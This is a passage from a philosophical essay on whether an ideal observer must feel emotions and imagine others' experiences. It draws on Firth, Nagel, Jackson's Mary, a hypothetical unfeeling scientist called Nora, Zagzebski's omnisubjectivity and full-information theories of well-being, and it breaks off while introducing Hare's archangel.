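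Campbell has further doubts about relying on what is normal. Suppose a disaster killed everyone except sadists and psychopaths. They would then be the normal human beings, and an observer who was otherwise normal might approve of torture. It is hard to believe that a change in the population could make torture right.

A defender of Firth could reply that "normal" means normal for human beings as they actually are now. The survivors' tastes would then make no difference, because the definition would still refer to ours. The American philosopher David Lewis, who held a related theory of value, saw that this doesn't fully remove the problem. If we had always been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", we would have fixed our standard by those dispositions in the same way, and we would have been right by that standard to call seasickness valuable. Lewis found this disturbing but kept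 his theory, and Campbell agrees that the problem isn't decisive.

His more persuasive point is that we don't want the observer to be normal for its own sake. Normal people are forgetful and like sugar, but nobody thinks an ideal observer must share these traits. If we exclude sadists and psychopaths because they lack a particular attitude to other people's welfare, we might as well put that attitude in the definition.

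### Writing empathy or care into the definition

Some philosophers have added empathy to the ideal observer. Wampler's *The Empathic Ideal Observer* (1998) combines Firth's theory with the psychologist Martin Hoffman's account of how empathy motivates people to help others. If Hoffman is right, an observer who empathises will usually want people to suffer less, which would answer Henson. Batson's experiment fits this, since the participants who imagined Sheri's feelings were much more willing to help her. Empathy with everyone would presumably produce a wish to help everyone. But the impartial sadist could also share people's pain, at least faintly, and enjoy having caused it. He would need concern as well as empathy to want to help them.

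The philosopher Alison Denham has proposed that the responses of ideal, empathetic agents constitute moral facts. In 2005, Andrew McGonigal argued that her account is unstable because what she says about these agents is inconsistent with a plausible principle about how anyone acquires concepts. He thought that one possible defence would require her to give up an advantage she claims over rivals such as Michael Smith, who appeals to what fully rational agents would want. The general worry is a fair one for any theory of this kind, because an observer stipulated to have a rich understanding of other people's feelings must also be able to have acquired the concepts it needs.

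Campbell's benevolent observer also cares impartially about everyone's welfare. It knows the relevant facts, reasons well, and has only the other psychological traits that these require, so it doesn't have to be normal. Philosophers have sometimes confused this kind of observer with Firth's. R. M. Hare, for instance, cited Firth for the view that the observer is equally benevolent to everyone affected.

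The standard objection to making the observer benevolent is that it decides the result in advance. In 1971, Harrison argued that if we give the observer only traits we approve of, and change them whenever it disagrees with us, we must already think we know what is right. Campbell replies that his definition isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because it never uses the term "morally valuable". He is also proposing an improved concept of moral value rather than analysing the one we have, which entitles him to build in what we care about. This seems logically right, but his observer can't persuade anyone who doubts that welfare matters, because they will ask why the observer should be benevolent.

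It is less clear whether Campbell's observer has emotions. He considers defining benevolence as a desire for everyone's welfare, which would be simpler, but he leans towards calling it care. He follows the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who points out that caring about someone involves more than wanting them to do well. If a friend is miserable and I only desire her welfare, I may be frustrated or disappointed, but if I care about her, I will tend to be sad for her. Campbell thinks we would want to know how a better version of ourselves would feel about people's welfare, as well as what it would want for them.

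Campbell doesn't insist on this choice and says it makes little difference to his theory, but it strongly affects whether the observer needs emotions. An observer that cares in Darwall's sense must at least be capable of sadness. An observer that only desires everyone's welfare could want the grain ships to stay in port without being capable of sadness, and could want this more strongly the more people would otherwise starve.

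## Can a being that has never felt anything know what others feel?

An observer that wants everyone to do well has to find out how they are doing. Most of us know what hunger or grief is like because we have felt it, or something close to it. An observer that had never felt anything would have to learn this some other way, or go without knowing it. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over very similar questions, such as whether humans can know what it is like to be a bat, or whether someone who has never seen colour can know what seeing it is like. Which of Firth's conditions an unfeeling observer can meet depends on the answer one accepts.

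### Bats and colours

Nagel (1974) says in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He picked bats because they are mammals and surely have experiences, but most of them find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, which is unlike any sense we have. He can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. At best, this tells him what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Hare's trumpet player makes the same mistake if he imagines living next door but keeps his own taste in music.

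Nagel thinks we can't do much better, because our imagination gets its material from our own experience, and we can't work out what sonar is like by adding to that experience or subtracting from it. But he thinks we can reasonably believe that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. He also thinks that the more similar two creatures are, the better one can understand the other's experience. Some blind people detect nearby objects by tapping a cane and listening, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

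This problem is worse for an unfeeling observer. We at least share fear and hunger with bats, but such an observer would share no feelings with anyone. Nagel adds in a footnote that we imagine a mental state by putting ourselves in a conscious state that resembles it, which is close to Vanderhoek's idea of an echo. If Nagel is right, a being that can't have any state resembling grief can't imagine grief in this way.

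Eight years later, Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) used a similar idea to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room with a black-and-white television. She has learned every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. If she does, her earlier information was incomplete, and since she had all the physical information, some information is not physical.

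The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a 2022 survey in which 82 per cent of respondents agreed with Jackson that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room. They could be right even if Jackson was wrong to conclude that physicalism is false.

### A scientist who has never felt grief

The philosopher Herbert Feigl had already described a similar case about feelings in 1958. He imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety watching a ceremony to commemorate the armistice. The Martian can predict everything the people there will do and say, but Feigl thought it would lack the kind of imagery and empathy that depends on having had such feelings oneself.

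Suppose Nora is a scientist who can see and hear but has never had an emotion, a pain or a pleasure. She knows every physical fact about grief, including what it does to the brain, and every functional fact, meaning what causes grief and what grief causes. She can predict that a certain widower will get through the funeral without trouble but break down eleven days later, when a parcel arrives addressed to his wife. Then surgeons supply whatever was missing in Nora's brain, her sister dies, and Nora grieves. Does she learn anything about grief?

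Most of us would probably say she does, as we do about Mary. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing she learns, and each answer has a different consequence for an observer like Nora before her operation.

**She learns new facts.** Jackson originally gave this answer. On this view, some facts about what grief is like are neither physical nor functional, and Nora didn't know them. An observer like her would not be omniscient, however much else it knew. It would also not be omnipercipient, because it couldn't vividly imagine facts it didn't know. Firth's first condition, omniscience, would then be enough to exclude an observer that had never felt anything, unless it could learn these facts in some other way.

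**She gains abilities.** David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that knowing what an experience is like consists of having certain abilities. Lewis listed the abilities to remember the experience, imagine it and recognise it when it comes again. He called this "knowing-how" rather than "knowing-that". Similarly, someone may learn all the facts about swimming from books and still be unable to swim. Lewis preferred this view because he thought the only alternative was incompatible with physicalism and explained nothing more.

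If Lewis and Nemirow are right, Nora could know every fact and still fail the imaginative requirement, because she couldn't vividly imagine the widower's grief. More information wouldn't help her. So, to return to the earlier question, requiring imagination would add something to requiring omniscience. Campbell could accept all this and say that an observer doesn't need the skill Nora lacks, just as his friend doesn't need to imagine enjoying beetroot chips.

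There are good objections to the ability view of knowing what an experience is like. The philosopher Earl Conee describes a woman called Martha, who is very good at visualising colours that lie between colours she has seen. Somebody tells her that cherry red, which she has never seen, is midway between burgundy and fire red. She is now able to imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it. The ability therefore isn't sufficient for this knowledge. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a person who couldn't imagine colours would still know what green is like while staring at something green. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that people need to know what an experience is like before they can acquire the relevant abilities, so the knowledge can't consist in having them.

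These objections don't help Nora, because she has neither the knowledge nor the ability, whichever explains the other. Martha's case also shows that the ability isn't enough for Firth's observer, who must actually imagine what people are going through.

**She becomes acquainted with grief.** Conee's own answer is that besides knowing facts and knowing how to do things, there is a third kind of knowledge, acquaintance. It is the most direct kind of familiarity, and the most direct way to be familiar with an experience is to have it. Before her sister's death, Nora knew all about grief as someone might know all about Venice without having been there. On this view she was already omniscient, but probably not omnipercipient, because it is hard to see how anyone could vividly imagine a feeling without being familiar with it or something like it. Critics reply that once Nora is acquainted with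 grief, she can also know a truth she couldn't know before, that the widower feels like *this*.

**She gains a concept.** Many physicalists accept that Nora gains new knowledge when she grieves but deny that she learns a new fact. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus and the fact is the same. Similarly, Nora already knew the facts about grief in scientific terms. Grieving lets her think about them using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept, which people usually get only by having the experience. Some philosophers think that using such a concept involves re-creating the experience in imagination. Nora couldn't do that with grief before she felt it, so she wasn't omnipercipient.

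Suppose an observer who has never felt anything knows every fact. She then meets Firth's first condition, omniscience. But his theory also depends on how she reacts, and people's reactions can depend on how they think of a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He has forgotten that he is John, so he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. Suppose he also knows that John's train leaves Amsterdam in ten minutes. He won't run for it until he realises that he is John, though many philosophers would say that this realisation doesn't teach him a new fact. If reactions to grief work the same way, it matters which concepts the observer uses to think about the facts, and knowing them all isn't enough.

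The comparison with Venus also creates a difficulty for physicalists. We can think about Venus in two ways because it has two properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. If phenomenal and scientific concepts also pick out grief by different properties, the one the phenomenal concept uses looks like the non-physical property Jackson was arguing for. Some physicalists reply that a phenomenal concept refers to the experience directly, without relying on any further property. If that reply fails, Nora was missing a fact after all.

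**Mary learns nothing, because she could already have worked it out.** Daniel Dennett thought we underestimate what it would be to know *everything* physical about colour. He thought that if someone tried to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana as she left the room, she would notice that it was the wrong colour. Another version of this reply is that we don't know all the physical facts, so we can't say what somebody who did could work out. Jackson eventually gave up his argument, writing in *Postscript on Qualia* that the redness of our reds "can be deduced in principle" from enough information about the physical nature of our world.

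If the same is true of grief, Nora could have been omniscient before she ever felt anything. It is less clear that she could have been omnipercipient, because deducing what a thing is like may not be the same as imagining it. A musician can work out from a score that a chord is dissonant without imagining its sound. Mary might be able to form an image of red from her textbooks, but she has a visual system that can produce one. Someone whose visual system couldn't produce any visual experience presumably couldn't form that image, and Nora was in a similar position before her operation.

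Philosophers therefore disagree much more about whether Nora is omniscient than about whether she is omnipercipient. The table shows what follows for an observer like Nora before her operation, assuming that omnipercipience includes imagining what other people feel.

| What she lacks | Does omniscience fail? | Does omnipercipience fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about what grief is like | Yes | Yes |
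| Abilities to imagine, remember and recognise grief | No | Yes |
| Acquaintance with grief | No | Yes, if vivid imagining requires acquaintance |
| A concept for facts she already knows | No, if knowing each fact in some form is enough | Yes |
| Nothing, because she could work it out | No | No, if working it out would let her imagine it |

### How far can imagination stretch?

Nora has never felt anything, but someone might lack only one emotion. The philosopher Peter Goldie describes Irene, an "icy-cool ice-scientist" who knows everything about the dangers of walking on ice but had such a sheltered upbringing that she has never been afraid. One day, out on the ice, she feels fear for the first time. Goldie thinks she then understands danger in a new way and can imagine other people's fear "from the inside".

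But Irene may have been able to imagine some of it already. Hume discusses a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If we lay out all the other blues for him, from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap. Hume thinks the man could form an idea of the missing shade from imagination alone. This contradicts Hume's principle that simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, but he considers the case too unusual to justify changing the principle.

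Some feelings do seem to be like the missing shade of blue. Someone who has felt both mild annoyance and fury can surely imagine being moderately angry. But the man can fill the gap in the blues because he knows the shades on either side, and emotions don't generally fall in a neat row. Jealousy, for example, isn't halfway between two other feelings. Someone might still be able to imagine it by combining fear of losing a person with resentment of a rival, but that is a different process from filling in a point between them.

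Hume seems to have thought it harder to imagine a feeling we have never had than a colour we have never seen. In his later work, he says that a mild-mannered man can form no idea of deep-rooted revenge, just before he repeats the example of the missing shade of blue. He doesn't say why the man couldn't start from his own small resentments and imagine something much stronger.

Blaiklock (2023) is more optimistic in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*. He thinks that someone who has never lost anybody can imagine what grief is like by drawing on other emotions and on what bereaved people have written. One has to try out the point of view of a person whose husband has died and who keeps noticing that his shoes are no longer by the door, rather than merely suppose that one's husband has died. Blaiklock thinks an experience is beyond our imagination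 only if it could not conceivably turn out just as we had imagined it. He mentions Katya, a young radio operator in Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*. At home she had imagined war as lost cats, screaming children and burning buildings, and when she gets to Stalingrad, she finds it just like that.

Katya's case shows that she imagined the war correctly, but not that she knew what it was like before she went. She might have imagined it wrongly, and she had to go to find out. An ideal observer that lacked one emotion would be in a better position than Katya, because it could check what it imagined against everything it knew about how the emotion works and what people say about it. How well real people who lack a feeling understand it in others is a separate, empirical question.

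None of this helps Nora. Blaiklock agrees that a creature that had never had an emotion couldn't imagine one, because it would have nothing to imagine it from. Nora is like someone who has never seen any colour trying to imagine a shade of blue.

The retired sailor who isn't currently seasick is much better off than either Nora or Irene. He has the relevant abilities and concepts, as well as past acquaintance with seasickness. But even that past acquaintance may not be strictly necessary. In *I Feel Your Pain*, Atiq and Duncan imagine God making an exact duplicate of the actor Elijah Wood, with the same memories and other mental and physical traits. They think it reasonable to suppose that the duplicate could have experiences exactly like Wood's. If so, the duplicate could presumably also imagine heartbreak as well as Wood can, even though it has never had its heart broken. An ideal observer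 that was capable of feeling could likewise imagine feelings it had never had.

### Could someone tell her?

If Nora can't imagine grief on her own, then on Lewis's view people who have grieved can't teach her what it is like by describing it. In a passage that Blaiklock quotes, Lewis says that you can't learn what a new and different experience is like by being told about it, "however thorough your lessons may be". The philosopher L. A. Paul agrees. She says that the durian, a fruit, has such a peculiar taste and smell that nobody can know what it is like without trying one, and she says the same about having a child.

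Blaiklock thinks that Paul goes too far. Someone without children knows what it is to love people and look after them, and can learn a lot by listening to parents. They can imagine a bored child pestering them all afternoon. They can even see what their imagination leaves out, since a parent can't make the child go away by thinking about something else. This seems right, but they can do this because they already have feelings that a description can draw on. C. S. Lewis began his memoir of his wife's death by saying that no one had told him grief felt so like fear. Readers who have been afraid learn something from this, but Nora would learn only that two feelings she has never had are alike.

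She could still learn to use the word "grief" correctly. Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that Mary already has the concepts she needs before she leaves her room, because she can borrow them from other speakers. Most of us talk about our car's gearbox in the same way, relying on mechanics to know what it is. Torin Alter replies that borrowing a concept is different from mastering it, and that Mary gains mastery when she sees red. An observer that had only borrowed the concept of grief could correctly say that the widower was grieving, but it would be relying on other people's understanding of grief.

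Nagel ends his paper by suggesting that we might develop an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in a way that made sense to beings who couldn't have them. He thinks comparisons such as saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet are of little use, but that the structure of an experience might be easier to convey. We could explain a good deal about sight to someone blind from birth, though he expects we would reach "a blank wall eventually".

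Nora might understand grief better than a blind person would understand red, because grief has a lot of structure. It is about a particular person, it changes over time, and it usually fades as the mourner builds a life in which the dead person has a smaller place. Blaiklock thinks somebody who has never grieved can understand all this and can also tell when grief is appropriate. How much grief hurts would be the hardest thing to convey, and a judge deciding how bad something was for the people who went through it would need to know that more than almost anything else.

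### Does empathy give us another person's pain?

Nora has no direct access to what someone else feels, but Atiq and Duncan argue that ordinary people don't either, even when they empathise. They ask what it would take for "I feel your pain" to be more or less literally true, and distinguish four possibilities. Two people might have the very same pain, entirely or in part, as they might share one umbrella. Or they might have two separate pains of the same kind, alike either exactly or only in some respects.

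Many philosophers think that two people can't have the very same pain, because a pain's identity depends partly on who has it. Atiq and Duncan allow that conjoined twins who share brain tissue might be at least a partial exception. They think two separate pains could in principle be exactly alike, but only if the two people's bodies, memories and personalities matched, since all of these may affect how a pain feels. Pains that are alike in some respects are common, such as those of two friends who get sunburnt on the same beach.

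So when we empathise with the widower, we are directly aware only of our own sadness, which resembles his. We have to learn about his by watching and listening to him. Unlike Nora, we have had a similar feeling, but that isn't enough by itself to tell us what he feels. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin makes this point with a variation on the Mary case. Marianna has left her black-and-white room and seen coloured chairs and abstract paintings, but never the sky. She knows what blue is like, but she may still believe that the sky looks to other people the way a red slide looks to her. Similarly, if a drug had given Nora a few hours of grief without any explanation, she might have had trouble knowing that this was what widowers feel, though she could probably have worked it out from everything she knows about grief's effects.

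Atiq and Duncan think the sample is valuable because it contains fine detail that fades quickly once the feeling stops. For example, someone who tastes an exotic fruit again after several years can feel reminded of something they had forgotten. Atiq and Duncan take this as a reason to share other people's pain repeatedly, not just once. They also argue that awareness of pain moves us to relieve it, which raises the separate question of whether anyone who fully understands a feeling must be motivated to act on it.

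If the detail fades, an observer may need to feel something while it is judging, and the retired sailor may know less about seasickness than he thinks. Atiq and Duncan offer two explanations for the fading. The first, suggested by research mostly on vision, is that human memory doesn't store everything in an experience. An ideal observer could avoid this problem by having a better memory. The second is that what we know by having an experience can't be fully translated into knowledge of facts. If so, even a perfect memory for facts wouldn't preserve it, and the observer would have to re-create the feeling whenever it needed the detail.

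### Prediction without the bat's perspective

Kawall points out that we can predict a bat's reactions without taking up its perspective, so perhaps none of this matters. A predictor needs only a reliable method, and Nora has one, since she can predict the day the widower will collapse.

Kawall also denies that we are "mere moral thermometers" that give correct readings without understanding them when we predict an ideal observer's approval. We can give reasons for our judgements, such as that an act involved torture or resembles other acts we condemn because of the suffering they caused. Nora can also give reasons, explaining that the widower isn't sleeping, has stopped eating, and would give up almost anything to have his wife back.

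But Firth's second condition requires the observer to imagine what people feel, and an observer could predict their reactions without doing that. Feigl's Martian can predict every word of the armistice ceremony without imagining anyone's sorrow. A good predictor doesn't even have to know whether there is any feeling behind the behaviour. Nagel points out that if a robot behaved like a person, we could describe both in the same functional terms, even if the robot experienced nothing.

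Someone who predicts only behaviour can also miss suffering that never shows. Suppose two patients have the same operation. One receives an anaesthetic that prevents pain. The other receives a drug that paralyses him and another that stops him from forming memories, but nothing for the pain. Both lie still throughout and say afterwards that they felt nothing. Anyone predicting only what the patients would do and say would make the same predictions for both, though what happens to the second patient is much worse. Nora could tell them apart because she also knows what is happening in their brains, and that the second patient is in a state that makes other patients scream.

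## Can one mind imagine everyone's feelings completely?

An observer that can feel can draw on its own feelings to imagine other people's experiences, as Nora could not before her operation. But Firth requires it to imagine every relevant experience vividly and at the same time. To judge the famine, it must imagine the hunger of several million people, the relief of a merchant whose grain sale has saved his business, and the boredom of the clerk who stamped the export papers.

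The number of feelings isn't a serious obstacle, because the observer is hypothetical and Firth can give it as large a mind as it needs. It would be a bigger problem if an ideal being could never have some of these feelings, or if having one ruled out having another. Philosophers of religion have argued about both possibilities, since many believers think that God knows exactly how each of us feels. Firth likened his observer to God, so their arguments bear on his theory too.

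### Can a being with nothing to fear understand fear?

In 1978, the philosopher David Blumenfeld argued that God's power conflicts with God's knowledge. His argument depends mainly on the second premise below, which Nagasawa (2003) sets out in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*.

1. An all-knowing being fully comprehends every concept, including fear, frustration and despair.
2. Nobody fully comprehends these concepts without having felt fear, frustration and despair.
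3. People feel fear when they think they are in danger, and frustration when something stops them from getting what they want.
4. Nothing can endanger or stop an all-powerful being, and an all-knowing one would be aware of this.
5. So no being is both all-powerful and all-knowing.

Firth's observer knows every fact and has no stake in the case, which creates a similar difficulty even though the observer doesn't have to be all-powerful. Suppose a mother stands at the window at midnight because her son hasn't come home. The observer knows that he fell asleep on the bus and will walk in at 12:20. Her dread comes from not knowing where he is, and the observer has never been ignorant of anything.

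In 2002, Torin Alter suggested three ways God could understand such feelings without being in the situations that cause them. God might perceive them in creatures, put them together in imagination from other feelings, or have false memories of them. Nagasawa replied that theists wouldn't accept any of these because they conflict with traditional Jewish and Christian doctrines about God.

Someone who only wants an ideal observer doesn't have to defend those doctrines. A false memory of dread would probably be enough for the observer to imagine dread, just as the duplicate of Elijah Wood could imagine heartbreak without ever having had its heart broken. The observer could even know that the memory was false. It would still have to imagine the mother's dread vividly while knowing that her son was safe, but people do something like this when they rewatch a thriller and still feel tense.

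### Copying every conscious state

In *Omnisubjectivity*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski tries to explain how God could know everyone's feelings as they experience them. She uses the word to mean a perfectly accurate and complete grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective. A God with this grasp would know what it is like to be you, your dog or a bat, as well as the facts about your lives.

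Zagzebski thinks that an all-knowing God must understand how Mary's state of mind changes when she leaves her black-and-white room, and that the only way to understand this is to have the experiences before and after the change, at least in imagination. Everyone agrees that the change happens, so her argument doesn't depend on whether Mary also learns a new fact. Nora could tell grief from relief by looking at a brain scan, but Zagzebski thinks understanding requires more than that.

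She models God's knowledge on human empathy, using an example from the philosopher Julinna Oxley. Oxley's friend had a difficult relationship with her mother, who has died. To empathise, Oxley has to imagine her friend's grief, perhaps mixed with anger and guilt, rather than the grief she would feel for her own mother. Oxley does this because she cares about her friend and wants to understand her. She stays aware that her feeling is a copy of someone else's, so she has both her friend's perspective and her own at once.

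God's empathy would copy beliefs, sensations, moods, desires and choices as well as emotions, all at full strength. Smith's spectator feels something weaker than the sufferer does. Zagzebski agrees that weaker feeling can be an advantage for humans, since someone who gets as angry as an angry friend may understand the situation no better than the friend does. But she thinks a weaker copy gives a poorer grasp of the emotion.

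Zagzebski argues that God can copy everyone's mind without acquiring their contradictory beliefs, because a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, but a copy of a judgement or choice is not itself a judgement or choice. For example, when a shopper realises that the sugar all over the supermarket floor has come from her own trolley, God feels her embarrassment without concluding that he has made a mess.

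This makes it easier to see how one mind could hold many people's experiences, but it also limits how complete the copies can be. A prisoner in despair is convinced that nobody will ever come for him, and this conviction is a large part of how his days feel. God copies the conviction without sharing it, and is aware throughout that the despair is somebody else's. Zagzebski accepts that this makes the copy inexact. The difference may matter most for the worst experiences, because people who are having them often can't imagine anything beyond them.

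The philosopher R. T. Mullins raises a moral objection he calls the problem of creepy divine emotions. If God perfectly copies every conscious state, he copies a torturer's enjoyment and a stalker's excitement. Since Zagzebski thinks a copy of an emotion is an emotion, God would apparently enjoy torture. She could reply that God feels this enjoyment only from the torturer's perspective and is horrified by it from his own. She allows that someone can empathise with a suicide bomber to understand him.

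A believer may still think that a perfectly good being couldn't enjoy torture even in this way. An ideal observer doesn't have to be perfectly good, but its approval is supposed to settle what is right. Suppose the torturer approves of what he is doing. If approval is a judgement, the observer can copy it without approving. But if approval is a feeling, as Hume and Smith thought, a copy of it is also approval, so the observer both approves and disapproves of the torture. To avoid this, a defender has to count only the reactions the observer has from its own perspective, which must be separate from all the perspectives it copies.

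Since publishing a book on the subject in 2023, Zagzebski has concluded that God is a "co-subject" of every conscious state she has. God would then have her experiences with her and wouldn't need to copy them. She describes this as a form of panentheism, the view that the world exists within God. An observer of this kind would have the prisoner's despair exactly as he has it. But it would have the torturer's enjoyment in the same way, and would be hard to call dispassionate, even in the narrow sense.

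### Imagining one person's possible lives

A related debate is about what is good for a single person. On full-information theories, something is good for you if you would want it for yourself once you fully understood, and could vividly imagine, the lives open to you. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is one version. In another, by the philosopher Peter Railton, what is good for you depends on what your fully informed self would want your actual self to want. If no mind could grasp all the lives open to one person, an observer that must grasp everybody's experiences faces an even greater difficulty.

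In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) argued that the same fact can be represented vividly in many ways. Suppose 20,000 soldiers died in a battle. A photograph of the graves, a letter from one soldier's mother, and a list of names that takes all night to read aloud could each make this fact vivid, and each might leave a person with different desires. Brandt therefore needs to specify which desires count in his theory.

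Firth has a partial answer. The best way to represent the fact that someone is having a certain experience is surely to imagine the experience as it feels to that person. But the observer must also react to the 20,000 deaths together, and its reaction might depend on how it combines them. Velleman also pointed out that nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's mind to make this possible, and different alterations might lead to different desires. Similarly, two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still disagree. Ben-Moshe quotes Thomas Carson's view that if ideal observers agreed about only some moral issues, the theory would support a position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

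The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati think the difficulty is more basic, because no single mind can fully grasp some combinations of lives. Suppose an ideal observer has to judge whether a strict farming community may take its children out of school at fourteen. Ruth left school at that age and has lived in the valley ever since. She gets up at five to milk the cows, sings hymns in the evening, and has never wondered whether to live any other way. Her cousin Clara grew up in the city and has had three careers and two husbands. To understand what is at stake, the observer has to imagine both lives as Ruth and Clara experience them.

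Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. If the observer imagines Clara's life and then Ruth's, it will remember Paris while milking the cows. It may enjoy the quiet as a relief from the city, though Ruth has no city life to be relieved from. If it imagines Ruth's life first, it will experience Clara's first party with a religious certainty that Clara never had.

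Sobel also considered a judge who forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. Each life would then feel as it should at the time. But the judge has to compare the lives from memory, and Sobel thought that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook might be quite unlike living it. For example, the judge would remember Ruth's hymns as someone who had also been through Clara's divorces.

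He had two odder worries about such a judge: the process might drive it mad, or it might become so used to perfection that it thought ordinary people would be better off dead. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses both as anthropomorphic. This seems fair if we can design the observer's mind however we like, but Firth has less freedom because he wanted the observer to be otherwise normal.

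Rosati's argument concerns the character of the person who judges. Norlin (1995) explains it in a review by contrasting the choice of a way of life with the choice of an ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change your tastes. But someone who decides whether to live attentively and sympathetically or to stay stubbornly insensitive to other people is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Rosati thinks that a judge able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer one. If she is right, the observer could be devout enough to appreciate Ruth's evenings and restless enough to appreciate Clara's careers, but it would have no independent reaction to the school rule.

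Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a short version of the objection. To compare how people with conflicting outlooks experience something, a judge would have to occupy all those outlooks at once, but occupying one excludes the others. He thinks this objection succeeds against the usual statement of full-information theories. Norlin is less convinced, pointing out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a judge leads to difficult problems, not that the judge is impossible.

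The objection is much stronger for some experiences than for others. Imagining one person's toothache doesn't seem to stop anyone from imagining another's delight at a wedding. The conflict arises when a feeling depends on something being absent from a person's mind. Ruth is content partly because she has never been tempted to leave, and the mother feels dread because she doesn't know where her son is.

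### Could the observer get round the conflict?

The simplest change is to let the observer imagine people's experiences one at a time. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, still thinks there is a good reason to idealise a judge, which is to give it an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. He compares this to an ice-cream test in which the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours. An observer could similarly clear its mind between Ruth's life and Clara's, but it would then need to remember both. Gwern reports that Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answered Rosati by arguing that someone with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints.

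Memory does seem to preserve quite a lot. An adult who once believed in Father Christmas can't lie awake on Christmas Eve in the same way now, but may remember very well what it was like. Although they have lost something of the original experience, they can still tell that it was better than lying awake before an exam.

Another option is to divide the observer's mind into compartments. One part imagines Ruth's life and knows nothing of the part that imagines Clara's, so it can share Ruth's contentment. But some part of the observer has to react to both lives. If that part learns only that Ruth is content, it knows her feeling as a fact without imagining it. If it feels Ruth's contentment, it does so while knowing about Clara's life, so the original conflict returns.

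A panel of observers would avoid this by never bringing the experiences together in one mind. An essay that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong in 2013 considers something similar while discussing how an artificial intelligence might work out what a person would want on reflection. The system would simulate many versions of the person, each having developed differently, and some of them would form a parliament that voted and made trades. None of them would need amnesia, but they might misjudge their own lives because none would have the experience to compare their life with all the others. The essay suggests that such misjudgments might be acceptable in a method for finding out what is good for someone but fatal to a theory of what makes it good.

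The panel's voting rule creates another problem if its verdict is supposed to make acts right. With a simple majority, forty contented farmers could outvote a girl who desperately wanted to stay at school. If every child had a veto, she would win. Choosing between these rules is a moral decision, and the panel can't vote on it without already having a rule.

Weakening the imaginative requirement seems more promising. An observer judging a burglary may have to imagine what it was like for the householder, the burglar and a neighbour who now sleeps badly, but it doesn't have to imagine being someone unconnected to the case, such as a medieval monk. Most cases don't involve outlooks that conflict as deeply as Ruth's and Clara's. A less demanding standard might also make the observer easier to understand. Kawall quotes Zagzebski's complaint that it is hard to imagine being omnipercipient, let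 alone how we would respond if we were.

We could also ask for less accuracy from the observer. Gwern argues that Sobel's objections depend on requiring a judge who never makes mistakes. A reader commenting on Gwern's essay imagines two people who live for one day. Alice spends it reading a good book, and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We can tell that Alice has the better life without living either one. Gwern replies that one easy comparison doesn't show that we can make them all. Another reader suggests that some lives may be incomparable, and that a theory of what is good for people can allow for this.

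Ideal observer theory could allow for something similar. If the observer's reactions make acts right or wrong, it can't be mistaken about whether an act is right or wrong, but it may not have a definite reaction to every act. It could firmly disapprove of exporting grain during the famine and have no settled reaction to the school rule. That isn't obviously a defect, since thoughtful people disagree about such rules.

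Campbell, who would drop the imaginative requirement, thinks physicalists should expect a completed neuroscience to show how each experience affects a person's welfare. He also considers Wiland's suggestion that only members of certain groups, such as a marginalised race, can fully appreciate some morally relevant facts. Campbell accepts that outsiders may find this extremely difficult, but he doubts it would be impossible for an ideal observer.

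Suppose neuroscientists could give Ruth's contentment a score. The observer would still need to know what the score meant and how it compared with the scores for Clara's very different pleasures. That seems to require knowing what at least some of the experiences were like. But this requirement is much weaker than omnipercipience, and an observer could meet it by imagining one life at a time.

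## Would full understanding of suffering have to move the observer?

Henson would say that even if the observer had imagined the hunger of each family in the famine district, it might still not mind. Some philosophers think nobody can fully grasp another person's suffering and remain indifferent to it. If they are right, Firth doesn't need to add benevolence to his list, because an observer that met his imaginative requirement would already want the suffering to stop.

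If full understanding moves everyone who has it, then a being that nothing can move doesn't fully understand. An observer without feelings or desires would be missing something about the famine, no matter how many facts it knew.

Being moved by suffering can mean wanting it to stop or having a feeling about it. An observer might want a pain to stop without feeling anything, like the one that desires everyone's welfare but can't be sad. Showing that understanding always brings a desire would therefore rule out only observers without desires. Ruling out observers without feelings takes a further argument that understanding also brings a feeling.

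### Hare's archangel

R. M. Hare connected understanding with desire. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he describes an ideal moral thinker called the archangel. The archangel has complete information and is completely impartial, according to Moral Apologetics' *Summary of John Hare's God's Call (Part 3)*, which covers a book by Hare's son.

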